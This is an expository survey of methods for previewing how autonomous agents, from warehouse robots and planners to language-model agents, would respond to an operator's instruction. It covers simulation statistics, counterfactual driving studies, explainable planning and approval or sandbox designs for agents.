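Suppose that on a certain shift the robot's usual route runs through aisle 4, where it has a 10% chance of meeting a person on each trip. The chance is 1% in aisle 5, where nobody is packing today, and 15% in the loading bay. The operator wants fewer encounters, closes aisle 4 and expects the robot to move over to aisle 5. In the simulation, the robot goes through the loading bay in 80% of runs and through aisle 5 in the other 20%. The chance of an encounter is then

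0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1% = 12.2%.

| Control input | Simulated route | Chance of meeting a person | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Aisle 4 | 10% | |
| Close aisle 4, as the operator imagines it | Aisle 5 | 1% | −9 points |
| Close aisle 4, with the policy simulated | Loading bay 80%, aisle 5 20% | 12.2% | +2.2 points |
| Close aisle 4 and the loading bay | Aisle 5 | 1% | −9 points |

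The robot obeys the closure in every run, but the closure still makes the warehouse more dangerous. The robot's choice of detour accounts for the whole difference between a 9-point fall in risk and a 2.2-point rise. If the robot chose the loading bay in fewer than about 64% of runs, closing aisle 4 alone would lower the risk. The operator has no way of guessing whether the policy is above or below that threshold.

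The operator can also use the simulation to look for a better input. Closing the loading bay as well sends the robot through aisle 5 and achieves the 9-point fall the operator originally wanted. This may delay the robot's deliveries, which the operator can check by running the same comparison with minutes of delay as Y.

### How many runs does the comparison need?

Each simulated trip ends in an encounter or it doesn't, so the computer has to estimate two percentages from a series of ones and zeros. With n independent runs per condition, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, is

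√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.122 × 0.878) / n] ≈ √(0.197 / n).

A common threshold for telling an effect from noise is two standard errors. An effect of 2.2 points meets it when the standard error is 1.1 points, or 0.011, which requires n ≈ 0.197 / 0.011² ≈ 1,600 runs per condition. Even then, random error would push the estimate below the threshold in about half of all previews. A four-in-five chance of clearing it requires about 3,200 runs per condition. With only 100 runs per condition, the standard error is 4.4 points, and roughly three previews in ten would show the closure lowering the risk.

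A fast simulator may manage thousands of runs while the operator waits, but a slow one won't. One remedy is to pair the runs. The computer gives each run with the input a partner without it, and the two share their random numbers, so the same people wander through the warehouse at the same times in both. Buffalo and colleagues give the variance of the average difference over M pairs as

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M,

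where Y₁ is the outcome with the input and Y₀ the outcome without it. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two outcomes tend to be high together and low together. Independent runs have a covariance of zero, so anything that makes the partners more alike reduces the noise.

How many runs the pairing saves depends on the warehouse. If the encounters come from busy spells that affect the whole building, so that the loading bay is occupied whenever aisle 4 is, and both are occupied whenever aisle 5 is, the covariance is about 0.07, and about 475 pairs give the same precision as 1,600 independent runs per condition. If people come and go independently in aisle 4 and the loading bay, the covariance is zero and the pairing saves nothing. If the same few workers move between the two places, one is empty when the other is occupied, and pairing makes the estimate less precise. Pairing helps most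 when the outcome covers a whole shift, because most of the shift is unaffected by the closure and cancels out in the subtraction.

Most simulators draw all their random numbers from a single sequence, determined by a starting number called the seed, and users try to pair runs by giving both the same seed. This fails if the robot in the closure run needs one extra random number to choose its detour. Every later event in that run then takes the number that would have gone to the next event, and the two simulated warehouses begin to differ for no physical reason. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, found that paired runs of epidemic models quickly lose their similarity after the first difference. This noise could make a purely beneficial measure, such as a vaccine, appear to increase disease.

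Buffalo and colleagues propose solving this by tying each random number to an event rather than to its position in a sequence. The program computes the number from the seed and a label such as "worker 7, 10:42, enters the loading bay?", so the worker makes the same move in both runs however many other random numbers the program has used. Klein and colleagues achieve the same result by giving each type of decision its own sequence and each simulated person a fixed place in it. In some of their applications, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

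The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a patient who sees one nurse in the baseline and another in the alternative. The random draw that decides infection could be tied to the appointment, in which case both runs share it, or to the particular patient and nurse, in which case they don't. A program can't settle this by itself, but it can run a simple check. If a simulated closure changes nothing except the number of random draws, the paired runs should be identical, and any difference between them is an artefact. An unaligned seed leaves the long-run averages correct, but it reduces efficiency and undermines any claim about a single pair of runs, such as "this is the collision the closure would have prevented".

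The warehouse operator needs fewer runs if the chance of an encounter in each place is already known. The computer then only has to record which route the robot takes and assign the known chance for that route, 15% or 1%. About 26 runs with the closure give a standard error of 1.1 points. This method fails if the robot picks its route according to where it sees people, because the chance of meeting somebody in the loading bay then depends on whether the robot chose to go there.

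### When the surroundings respond as well

In the warehouse example, the people ignored the robot. On a road, other drivers brake when the car in front brakes, so the environment model also has to contain policies for those drivers.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has simulated what its cars would have done without a human's input, after the input had already been applied. In 2019 its test cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over at any time. Each takeover had a real outcome, but the baseline, which was what the car would have done by itself, had to be simulated. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The simulation started from the car's position and motion just before the takeover and ran the driving software that the car had been using that day, to see where the car would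 have gone over the next few seconds. It then checked whether this path crossed anyone else's recorded path.

If the simulated car's path crossed that of a recorded vehicle, this did not yet count as a collision. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, which leaves out the takeover, the car keeps slowing and the recorded driver runs into it, which a real driver would probably have avoided. For cases like this, the computer replaced the recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve when something unexpected happens in front of them.

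More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts. Another 18 contacts really occurred, a count that includes 65,000 miles driven without an operator. The number of simulated contacts depends on the models of human reactions, which gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary in how quickly they notice things. Schwall and colleagues call such results "informative, but not definitive". The records alone would have been misleading, because nearly all the takeovers ended without a crash but, according to the simulations, nearly all would have done so without the operator's intervention.

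### Looking back and looking ahead

The Waymo study examined what would have happened in a particular past episode. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes this kind of question from the operator's. A driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about the effect of an action. If the driver wonders afterwards whether the hard braking prevented the accident, they have to imagine a different past while taking into account what actually happened.

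The two questions need different information, as Zhang and colleagues show with models that generate driving video. In one of their examples, a car approaches a junction and a red car then emerges from a side street. They asked what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. A model that receives only the video before the junction and the new action has no information about the red car, and may generate a plausible road without it. To answer properly, it also needs the recording of what happened next. The researchers tested two world models against a driving simulator, which could replay the same world under a different action to give the true answer. Neither model's direct predictions matched that answer, but adding evidence from the recording brought both closer.

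This failure is harmless for a preview because no recording of the future exists, so a forecast from the present state and the intended input uses all the available information. But a method that explains past episodes well may do so because it uses recordings of them, which a preview can't have.

### Overriding a trained controller for a while

Many of the methods needed for closed-loop previews already exist in research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented among them.

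Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, present a system that comes close to previewing a takeover. A user asks a question in ordinary language, a language model translates it into a simulation, and a second one comments on the resulting graphs. The test case was a set of four connected water tanks with two pumps. The agent controls the pump voltages and tries to keep the two lower tanks at set levels, which is awkward because each pump affects both. The system can answer three kinds of "what if" question:

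- *A different action.* The user names a value, such as 2.5 volts for the first pump, and the simulation holds it for a chosen period.
- *A different manner.* The user asks for more cautious or more aggressive behaviour. The system takes the agent's original series of actions and moves only a fraction α of the way towards each one. With α at 0.3, a pump at 2 volts whose next setting was 4 volts goes to 2.6. Values above 1 exaggerate the changes.
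- *A different policy.* The user describes another controller, for example one that switches the pumps between two fixed settings. A language model writes the program for it, and others check the result and help to correct errors.

In the published examples, the override lasts from second 4,000 to second 4,200, and then the trained agent takes control again. From that point the simulation is closed-loop, because the agent responds to the water levels that the override left behind. During the override, the simulation is open-loop for the first two kinds of question, because neither a fixed voltage nor a smoothed copy of the agent's old actions responds to the tanks.

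One such run showed a side effect that a preview should catch. Just after a change of target, the level in the first tank tended to move the wrong way before recovering. A user could ask what would happen if the pumps did the opposite. In the simulation, this immediately reduced the problem in the first tank but worsened it in the second, and overall control got worse.

The researchers mainly tested whether the system understood its users. With a few worked examples in its instructions, the best language model assigned 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation, and it always extracted the right settings. The researchers did not run a user study, so we don't know whether the answers help anyone run a plant. The published questions concern a recorded run, but the method doesn't require one. The same simulation could start from the tanks' current levels and preview what would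 happen if an operator took over the pumps for 200 seconds and then returned control to the agent.

### Letting a language model question the simulator

An operator may not know which "what if" question to ask. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a method in which a language model chooses the questions. The user asks why a vehicle did something, and the model sends commands to a driving simulator to find out. It can add a vehicle, remove one, force one to carry out a manoeuvre from a given moment, or query what one was doing. It revises its explanation after each simulation and stops when it has enough information or after ten rounds.

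In one scenario, a car changes to the left lane after a second car cuts in ahead of it. When the model removes the second car, the first car stays in its lane. When the model forces the first car to stay in its lane, safety and efficiency both drop. From these two runs, the model can infer that the second car caused the lane change. The simulated vehicles plan their own routes, so they respond to each intervention.

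Gyevnár and colleagues tried this with five language models in ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation for correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account, and then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table compares explanations the models wrote alone with those they wrote with the simulator.

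| Language model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, with simulator | Goals predicted, alone | Goals predicted, with simulator | Actions predicted, alone | Actions predicted, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
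| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

The simulator raised correctness for every model, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points. Without any explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. The researchers also report the best-scoring round for each explanation that used the simulator, while a model working alone had only one attempt, so part of the gain may come from selecting the best round. The judge was not a person, which Gyevnár and colleagues name as a limitation.

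The language models' failures matter more for previews, because a model that picks the "what if" questions for an operator may skip the cases in which an intervention goes wrong. When a scenario included a vehicle that behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored the behaviour, and they never proposed a test in which a vehicle did something foolish. They also handled vehicles hidden from view poorly.

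As published, AXIS explains past actions, but its simulator can also run forward from the present, so it could produce a preview with few changes. In the 2025 version of the paper, Gyevnár and colleagues say that any simulator will work if it can override an agent's policy and then continue from a given state, which covers most multi-agent training environments. AXIS can already force a vehicle to change lanes, which corresponds to a steering command. It has no command for a constraint such as a closed lane, so a developer would have to add one that changes the road and lets the vehicles choose their own routes.

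### Working backwards from the wanted action

Sometimes the operator knows what the agent should do and wants to know how to get it to do that. An ordinary world model can't show this directly because it only predicts forward in time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) add a second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, that predicts the earlier state from the later one and the action in between.

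The user names the action the agent should have taken. The forward model predicts the state this action would have led to, and the reverse model generates a picture of the state that should have come before that predicted state. In the introductory example, a user uses this to learn that a robot's behaviour depends on the colour of a pallet, and changes the pallet.

An online study tested the pictures with 70 people. Participants watched an agent in a simple video game fail to make coffee in four scenarios where somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to name the object and what had happened to it, and one of 16 possible answers was correct. Everybody saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's progress. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw, beside each snapshot, the picture of what the agent had expected.

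| What had changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was blocked | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

People with the pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported a lower mental workload. They took about as long as those without them, averaging 3.55 minutes per scenario compared with 3.68.

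The gain is large, though the task suited the method. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that any disturbance would disrupt its behavior. A picture of what such an agent expects therefore looks much like the room before somebody tampered with it, and the control group had no similar picture to compare with the snapshots. An agent trained in many different rooms may not expect any single layout that could be drawn.

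The reverse world model explains a past choice and doesn't simulate a control input. It can suggest an input, though, by showing how the surroundings would have to differ for the agent to choose the wanted action. Singh and colleagues expect that users could steer an agent by rearranging its environment, but they did not test this. The method also doesn't check that the agent would choose the wanted action in the state it depicts. A forward simulation could check this. If the picture shows a clear path through aisle 5, the operator can clear aisle 5 in a simulated copy of the warehouse and run the policy to see whether the robot takes that path.

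## How can an instruction be tried out on a planner or a rule-based agent?

A computer can run the trained pump controller from the last section, but nobody can tell from its network why it picks a certain voltage. Planners and belief-desire-intention agents have decision procedures that people can read as well as run. A planner starts from a list of possible actions, each with conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps a library of ready-made plans and picks one by checking explicit conditions against its stored information about the world. A computer can preview an instruction to either type by running the agent's own code on it, and can often trace the result to a particular condition or goal.

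### Writing the instruction into the planning problem

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people computer-generated plans from three settings and collected 168 questions about them. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about nine in ten were about why the plan contained one thing rather than another. People most often asked why an action was in the plan at all (75 questions). The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) cites several studies that found the same pattern.

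Such a question comes close to being an instruction. Someone who asks why a robot drives to shelf 2, when it could have stayed put, could just as well forbid the trip. Krarup and colleagues answer the question by imposing the ban on a copy of the problem:

1. The person states a constraint, for example that a certain action must not occur, must occur, or must occur before another.
2. A program writes the constraint into a copy of the planning problem.
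3. The original planner solves the altered problem.
4. A separate checker confirms that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
5. The screen shows the old and new plans side by side, with their costs, and colours the differences.

The person can then add another constraint and repeat the process. Krarup and colleagues present this as a way to explain plans, but it also works as a preview because it simulates the person's input.

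The second step needs no change to the planner. To forbid an action, the program adds a statement, "not yet done", that is true at the start and becomes false if the action is taken. The goal now requires this statement to be true at the end, so any plan containing the action fails. To require an action, the program adds the statement "done", which only that action can make true, and puts it in the goal. Each ban covers one specific action, such as one robot driving from one shelf to the next, so closing an aisle would take a separate ban for every robot and every way into the aisle.

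### A worked example

Krarup and colleagues use the running example of a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Before a robot can store a pallet, one of the robots has to prepare the shelf, which it can't do while carrying a pallet. Each shelf has room for only one robot. A plan is better the fewer minutes it takes to get both pallets in place.

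In the original plan, Tom prepares shelves 6 and 1 and then drives to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets. A supervisor might think the drive to shelf 2 is a waste and want to forbid it. In the new plan, which omits this drive, Tom blocks shelf 1 and has to go back to fetch the second pallet, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 for 11 minutes with the first. The last column of the table gives the control effect.

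| Instruction | What the robots do | Minutes | Control effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Tom prepares the shelves and moves aside, Jerry delivers both pallets | 20.0 | |
| Tom must not drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | Tom delivers the second pallet while Jerry waits | 23.5 | +3.5 |
| Tom must load the second pallet at some point | The same plan as in the row above | 23.5 | +3.5 |
| Tom must prepare shelf 4 at some point | Tom prepares shelf 4, then the robots follow the original plan | 23.0 | +3.0 |
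| Tom must prepare shelf 1 at least 8 minutes later | Jerry waits for Tom to prepare the shelf and leave | 27.5 | +7.5 |
| At minute 3, Tom must load the second pallet instead of preparing shelf 6 | No plan exists | | |

In the third and last rows, the instruction is for Tom to load the second pallet, but the timing differs. If the planner can choose when he does it, the instruction adds three and a half minutes. If Tom has to do it at minute 3, both robots end up holding pallets with no shelf ready, and neither can prepare one. A supervisor who interrupts a task faces the second case, so the preview has to start from the present state, not from the beginning of the plan.

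The instruction about shelf 4 shows that a planner can follow an instruction only literally. No pallet needs shelf 4, so Tom prepares it, carries on as before and finishes three minutes late. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter encoding that requires the action to contribute to a goal, but the planner then found a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts the first pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. A supervisor would easily see this in the plan, but not in a confirmation that the robots could comply.

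### When the planner's search falls short

A planner's time limit can distort the comparison. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from standard planning benchmarks. The constraint typically added less than four seconds to the search, but in 86 cases the planner found no plan within the limit, which was three minutes for most problems, though one may have existed. A preview should distinguish an impossible instruction from one for which the planner ran out of time.

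More surprisingly, some constraints led to better plans. This could not happen with a perfect planner, because every plan that obeys the constraint also solves the original problem. In the most extreme case, a constraint cut a plan's duration from 256 to 171, or by about a third. The original plan was poor, and the constraint happened to steer the search toward a better one. The comparison still correctly shows an operator the constraint's effect, since the agent would have carried out the poor plan if left alone. But it gives little reason to keep the constraint, because a longer search without it might do as well or better.

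Krarup and colleagues also tested the interface with 20 people. Ten saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them side by side without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Several participants still wanted to know the reason for each change. The study measured satisfaction, not whether people chose better plans. Because both groups saw the new plan, it also can't show how much previewing the new plan helped.

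### What to give up when no plan fits

The method of Krarup and colleagues can show that no plan satisfies an instruction, but not which other demands conflict with it. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, describe a tool that finds these conflicts by looking for minimal unsolvable goal subsets. These are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. In their delivery example, two trucks have three units of fuel each. If the user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid a certain road, the answer is that the same truck could then no longer deliver two particular packages, which is another of the user's wishes.

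Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, add minimal correction sets, the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. Each correction has to include at least one goal from every conflict. Suppose a warehouse operator wants aisle 4 closed, the loading bay closed, an order out by noon and the robot recharged by noon. There are two conflicts:

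- the order can't leave by noon with both aisle 4 and the loading bay closed;
- the robot can't both deliver the order and recharge by noon.

The operator can resolve both conflicts by giving up the order's noon deadline. Otherwise, the operator has to give up the recharging and reopen either aisle 4 or the loading bay. The program can list these three corrections, but only the operator can decide which is least bad.

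Fouilhé and colleagues collected their question types from future users at a manufacturing company. One of them is "What if I enforce this?", a request for a preview. The answer lists goals that would become unattainable and doesn't include a new plan. It therefore holds for every possible plan, whereas a comparison of two plans may show differences that arise only from how the planner happened to search. But an operator also needs to know which of the many possible plans the agent will follow, which a list of conflicts can't show.

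Other systems help the person choose. *RADAR-X* (2020) takes a set of actions that a person wants in a plan. If no plan can include them all, it finds the subsets that can be included, asks which one the person prefers and suggests a plan that includes that subset. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool for the people who schedule the Perseverance rover's activities. When an activity doesn't fit into the schedule, Crosscheck shows the schedulers why and which constraints they would need to change.

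### Do goal conflicts help people plan?

The first test of Eifler and Hoffmann's tool had only six participants, all planning researchers. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) then ran a much larger study, with 100 people on each of three tasks. Participants chose which goals to enforce, looked at the resulting plan and tried again. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. Only half the participants could ask why a plan left out a goal or why no plan existed.

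In a task about a parent's afternoon of shopping and driving children to activities, people who could ask questions scored significantly higher throughout the half-hour. In a delivery task with limited fuel, the groups scored similarly at first, but those who could ask questions had a significant advantage after about 15 minutes. In a Mars rover task, they had a higher average score, but the difference was not significant. The rover task had 102 conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 in the other two, and people who had used the tool before did better at the rover task.

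These results probably overstate the benefit. Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and reported a 25% dropout rate among first-time users. They had no similar way to screen the comparison group for engagement, so the group with questions may have had more diligent people. The advantage in the parent's task is still good evidence that knowing the conflicts helps people choose among goals, at least when they use the tool.

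Fouilhé and colleagues then tested whether it helps to ask questions in ordinary language. Of the 131 participants, all of whom could get explanations, 66 typed their questions to a language model or picked from its suggestions, and 65 chose from fixed templates. The task had 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Average scores were almost the same, at 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27, although people rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful. In a sample of 100 questions, the language model correctly identified both the type and the subject of the question in 91. Most of the errors led it to ask for needless clarification or to answer without consulting the planner's conflict analysis. Answering without that analysis is risky in a preview, because the user may think the answer comes from the planner.

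### The dry run of a rule-based agent

A belief-desire-intention agent selects its next plan from a stored set, without a search. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. In each reasoning cycle, the agent takes in new information, updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose conditions hold and carries out the next step.

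Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a dry run for such agents. Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. It has to keep a set distance from the storage drums. An inspector wants to check that it will respect this rule and asks why it can't drive to a particular spot, Waypoint X, which lies within the forbidden distance. The dry run has four steps:

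1. A component called the Explainer identifies the stored plan for going to Waypoint X.
2. It triggers the agent's reasoning on that instruction.
3. The agent checks the plan's conditions against its beliefs and finds that one fails.
4. The Explainer reports the failed condition, which is that the map places the waypoint closer to a drum than the rover may go.

This simulates the human's input because the inspector chooses the instruction. Luckcuck and colleagues compare it to earlier work by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, in which an agent reruns its reasoning internally to judge the ethical consequences of its own actions.

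The dry run requires a change to the reasoning cycle. Normally, new information triggers the cycle, and the agent carries out the plan it selects. The modified cycle must let the Explainer submit a particular instruction for evaluation, and must report what prevents the agent from selecting the matching plan. Luckcuck and colleagues have designed this change but leave building it to future work.

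The example also covers only an instruction that should fail. If the rover's rules contain a mistake and every condition holds, the modified cycle has to stop before the wheels turn and then delete the trial goal. Otherwise the rover would carry out an instruction that the inspector only meant to test. A dry run is also least informative when the instruction is accepted, because it shows which plan the agent would start but not what would happen along the way. Later conditions, such as having enough battery for the return journey, depend on how the world changes. To check them, the computer also needs an environment model with which to simulate the journey.

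### Shorter explanations and trust

Reporting one failed condition is easy, but an agent's choice may depend on dozens of beliefs and preferences. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how to select the relevant ones. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can get it from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. To use the kitchen, the agent needs a staff card, either its own or someone else's. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If they ask why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of those parts are relevant: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

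The method represents the agent's goals and plans as a tree, finds where the two actions branch, and removes the reasons that apply equally to both. Winikoff tested this on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one became.

Winikoff also ran an online study with two imaginary systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three scenarios. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or answered questions about trust inconsistently. The table lists the nine hypotheses and the results.

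| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People prefer contrastive explanations to full ones | Yes in two scenarios, the opposite in two, no significant preference in two |
| Contrastive explanations get higher quality ratings | No significant difference |
| People more often find their level of detail about right | No significant difference |
| They lead to more trust than full explanations | Yes, for both systems |
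| They make people feel they understand the system better | In one of six scenarios |
| They make people more confident that the system acted correctly | In two of six scenarios |
| Either type leads to more trust than no explanation | No |
| Either type gives more confidence in correct behaviour than no explanation | No, and full explanations gave less in two scenarios |
| Trust in each system goes with trust in technology generally, but only moderately | Yes |

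Contrastive explanations had their clearest advantage on trust, where median scores were about half a point higher on a five-point scale. The single positive result on understanding is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Winikoff also treats both systems as trustworthy, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a system behaving badly, as an inspector must.

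All the questions were about past actions, but the comparison in a preview also has to match what the person expected. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never expected a toss. An operator who closes an aisle and expects the robot to take aisle 5 needs to know why it would choose the loading bay over aisle 5.

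### An exact choice in an approximate world

A preview can run the real decision procedure of a planner or rule-based agent, so it doesn't have to approximate the agent's response to an instruction. The previewed response is exact if the preview uses the same code, starting state and stored information as the agent. For a planner, the preview also needs the same computing time and random numbers, because a search that stops earlier or makes different random choices may return a different plan.

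The prediction of what happens after the decision depends on the planner's model of the world. Suppose that driving between shelves 6 and 1 in the warehouse of Krarup and colleagues really takes six minutes instead of the four in the model. If the robots carry out the same steps in the same order, the original plan takes 24.0 minutes instead of 20.0, and the plan in which Tom may not drive to shelf 2 takes 29.5 instead of 23.5. The real control effect is then 5.5 minutes instead of the predicted 3.5. Part of the error cancels in the subtraction, but the rest remains because Tom makes the slow trip more often in the second plan.

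Rerunning the planner can't reveal this error, since the planner uses the same wrong travel time to choose the plan and to predict its result. The nuclear rover has the same weakness. If someone moves a drum without updating the map, the dry run may not flag a waypoint right beside the drum. Even a mathematical proof of the agent's behaviour may not help. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a program that can exhaustively check a rule-based agent's code and prove, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but this doesn't prove that the rover is there.

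To catch such errors, a developer can run the agent in a separate simulator built from independent measurements. The planner still chooses the actions, but the simulator determines how long they take and whether they succeed. If Tom arrives late, the simulator sends the delay back to the planner, which may change the rest of the plan as it would in the real warehouse.

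## How can an instruction to a language-model agent be previewed?

A language-model agent accepts any sentence as an instruction, whereas a planner accepts only a fixed form, such as a ban on one action. The agent's policy is a language model that a surrounding program, often called a harness, runs in a loop. The harness gives the model the instruction and the history so far, carries out the tool call the model writes, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. *Planarian* (2026) lists what these tools can change: files and running programs on the local machine, and the state of outside services on the network.

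Suppose a manager types "Cancel my Thursday meetings and let people know." This could mean this Thursday's meetings or every Thursday's, and a small change of wording could change what the agent does. The agent may also respond differently to the same sentence each time, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution. It works on the manager's real calendar, and once it has emailed twenty clients, nobody can take the messages back.

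### Approving one action at a time

The usual safeguard is to ask the person before a risky action. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling a page. It goes ahead.
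- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button. A second language model judges whether to ask the user.

This keeps the number of interruptions down, but the user gets only a yes-or-no question, with no simulation of either answer.

Magentic-UI also shows its plan before it starts. The user can edit the steps or type a comment, and the system then writes a revised plan. This is half of a closed-loop preview, since it shows how the agent responds to an instruction but not how the agent's actions would affect the environment. For example, a plan may contain the line "Cancel Thursday's meetings" without listing the meetings.

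According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Devin present file changes as a diff, a list of the lines that the change removes and adds. A diff shows exactly what approval will do to the file, but not what the agent will do next or what it will try if the user refuses. A later section discusses *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which tests approval screens that connect a request with the agent's earlier actions.

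### Simulation-in-the-loop

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that when people approve an agent's actions one step at a time, they have to work out the later consequences in their heads. It proposes "simulation-in-the-loop", in which the agent shows the user several simulated futures before the user commits to one. Many language-model agents already search through alternatives internally, and the proposal would make that search visible to the user.

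In the paper's example, an agent planning a trip through several cities wants to book a cheap connection with a one-hour layover. An ordinary approval prompt would show only this option. The simulation also shows that the connection has a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight with a longer layover avoids the risk for $50 more, and that flying into a different airport would give the user other options. Paying the extra $50 makes sense if a delay would cost the traveller more than about $167. If the true risk were 10%, the threshold would be $500, so the choice depends heavily on the accuracy of the risk estimate.

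The simulated futures in this example start from the agent's own options, and each becomes a preview of a control input when the user picks that option. The example doesn't cover an instruction the user makes up, such as "keep me out of airports with long queues". Previewing one would require the agent to plan again under the new instruction and the system to simulate the result.

He and Lim describe three design choices:

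- *Depth* is how far ahead the simulation runs. A short one may stop before the missed connection, while a long one piles uncertainty on uncertainty.
- *Breadth* is how many futures the user sees. One future hides the alternatives, and many can overwhelm the user, especially if they are nearly identical.
- *Granularity* is how detailed each future is. Executing real code gives rich information but takes time. A language model's rough sketch is fast but may leave out something critical.

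These choices draw on the same limited computing budget. With 20 simulated runs per option, four options require 80 runs, and an estimated risk of 30% still has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The paper reports no experiment. He and Lim also doubt that a language model can reliably simulate its own future, since it may invent details, overlook dependencies or be too optimistic. The methods below differ mainly in what they use to simulate that future.

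### Running the agent on a copy

The most direct method is to let the real agent carry out the instruction somewhere harmless:

1. The system copies the files, the running programs and the agent's history into a sandbox, an isolated environment.
2. It gives the instruction to the agent, whose tools now act on the copy.
3. It lists what has changed.
4. The person keeps the changes, discards them, or rewords the instruction and starts again from a fresh copy.

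Coding agents already work much like this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents like OpenAI's Codex, which run each task in its own cloud sandbox with a snapshot of the files and restricted network access. If the programmer reviews a diff before merging the result, they see how their instruction would change the project, with its current state as the baseline.

Keeping the sandbox's files also avoids the problem of the agent's randomness, because the programmer accepts the result of a run that has already happened. The preview is exact as long as nobody changes the original files in the meantime. The manager with the Thursday meetings has a harder problem, because an agent that writes emails in a sandbox and then starts again on the real account may write different emails the second time. The system should instead store the approved emails and send those.

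When a second run is unavoidable, the person needs a forecast from many runs, which takes a lot of computation. In the digital office tasks in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents without a safeguard used about 135,000 tokens, or word fragments, per task. At that rate, twenty runs with an instruction and twenty without would use about 5.4 million tokens.

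*TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that going back to an earlier state often means restoring saved files and relaunching a program from scratch, so agents explore fewer alternatives. It proposes forking the live session instead, or duplicating it while it runs. The forks let an agent try out its own options, but a person could also use them to compare two instructions from the same moment.

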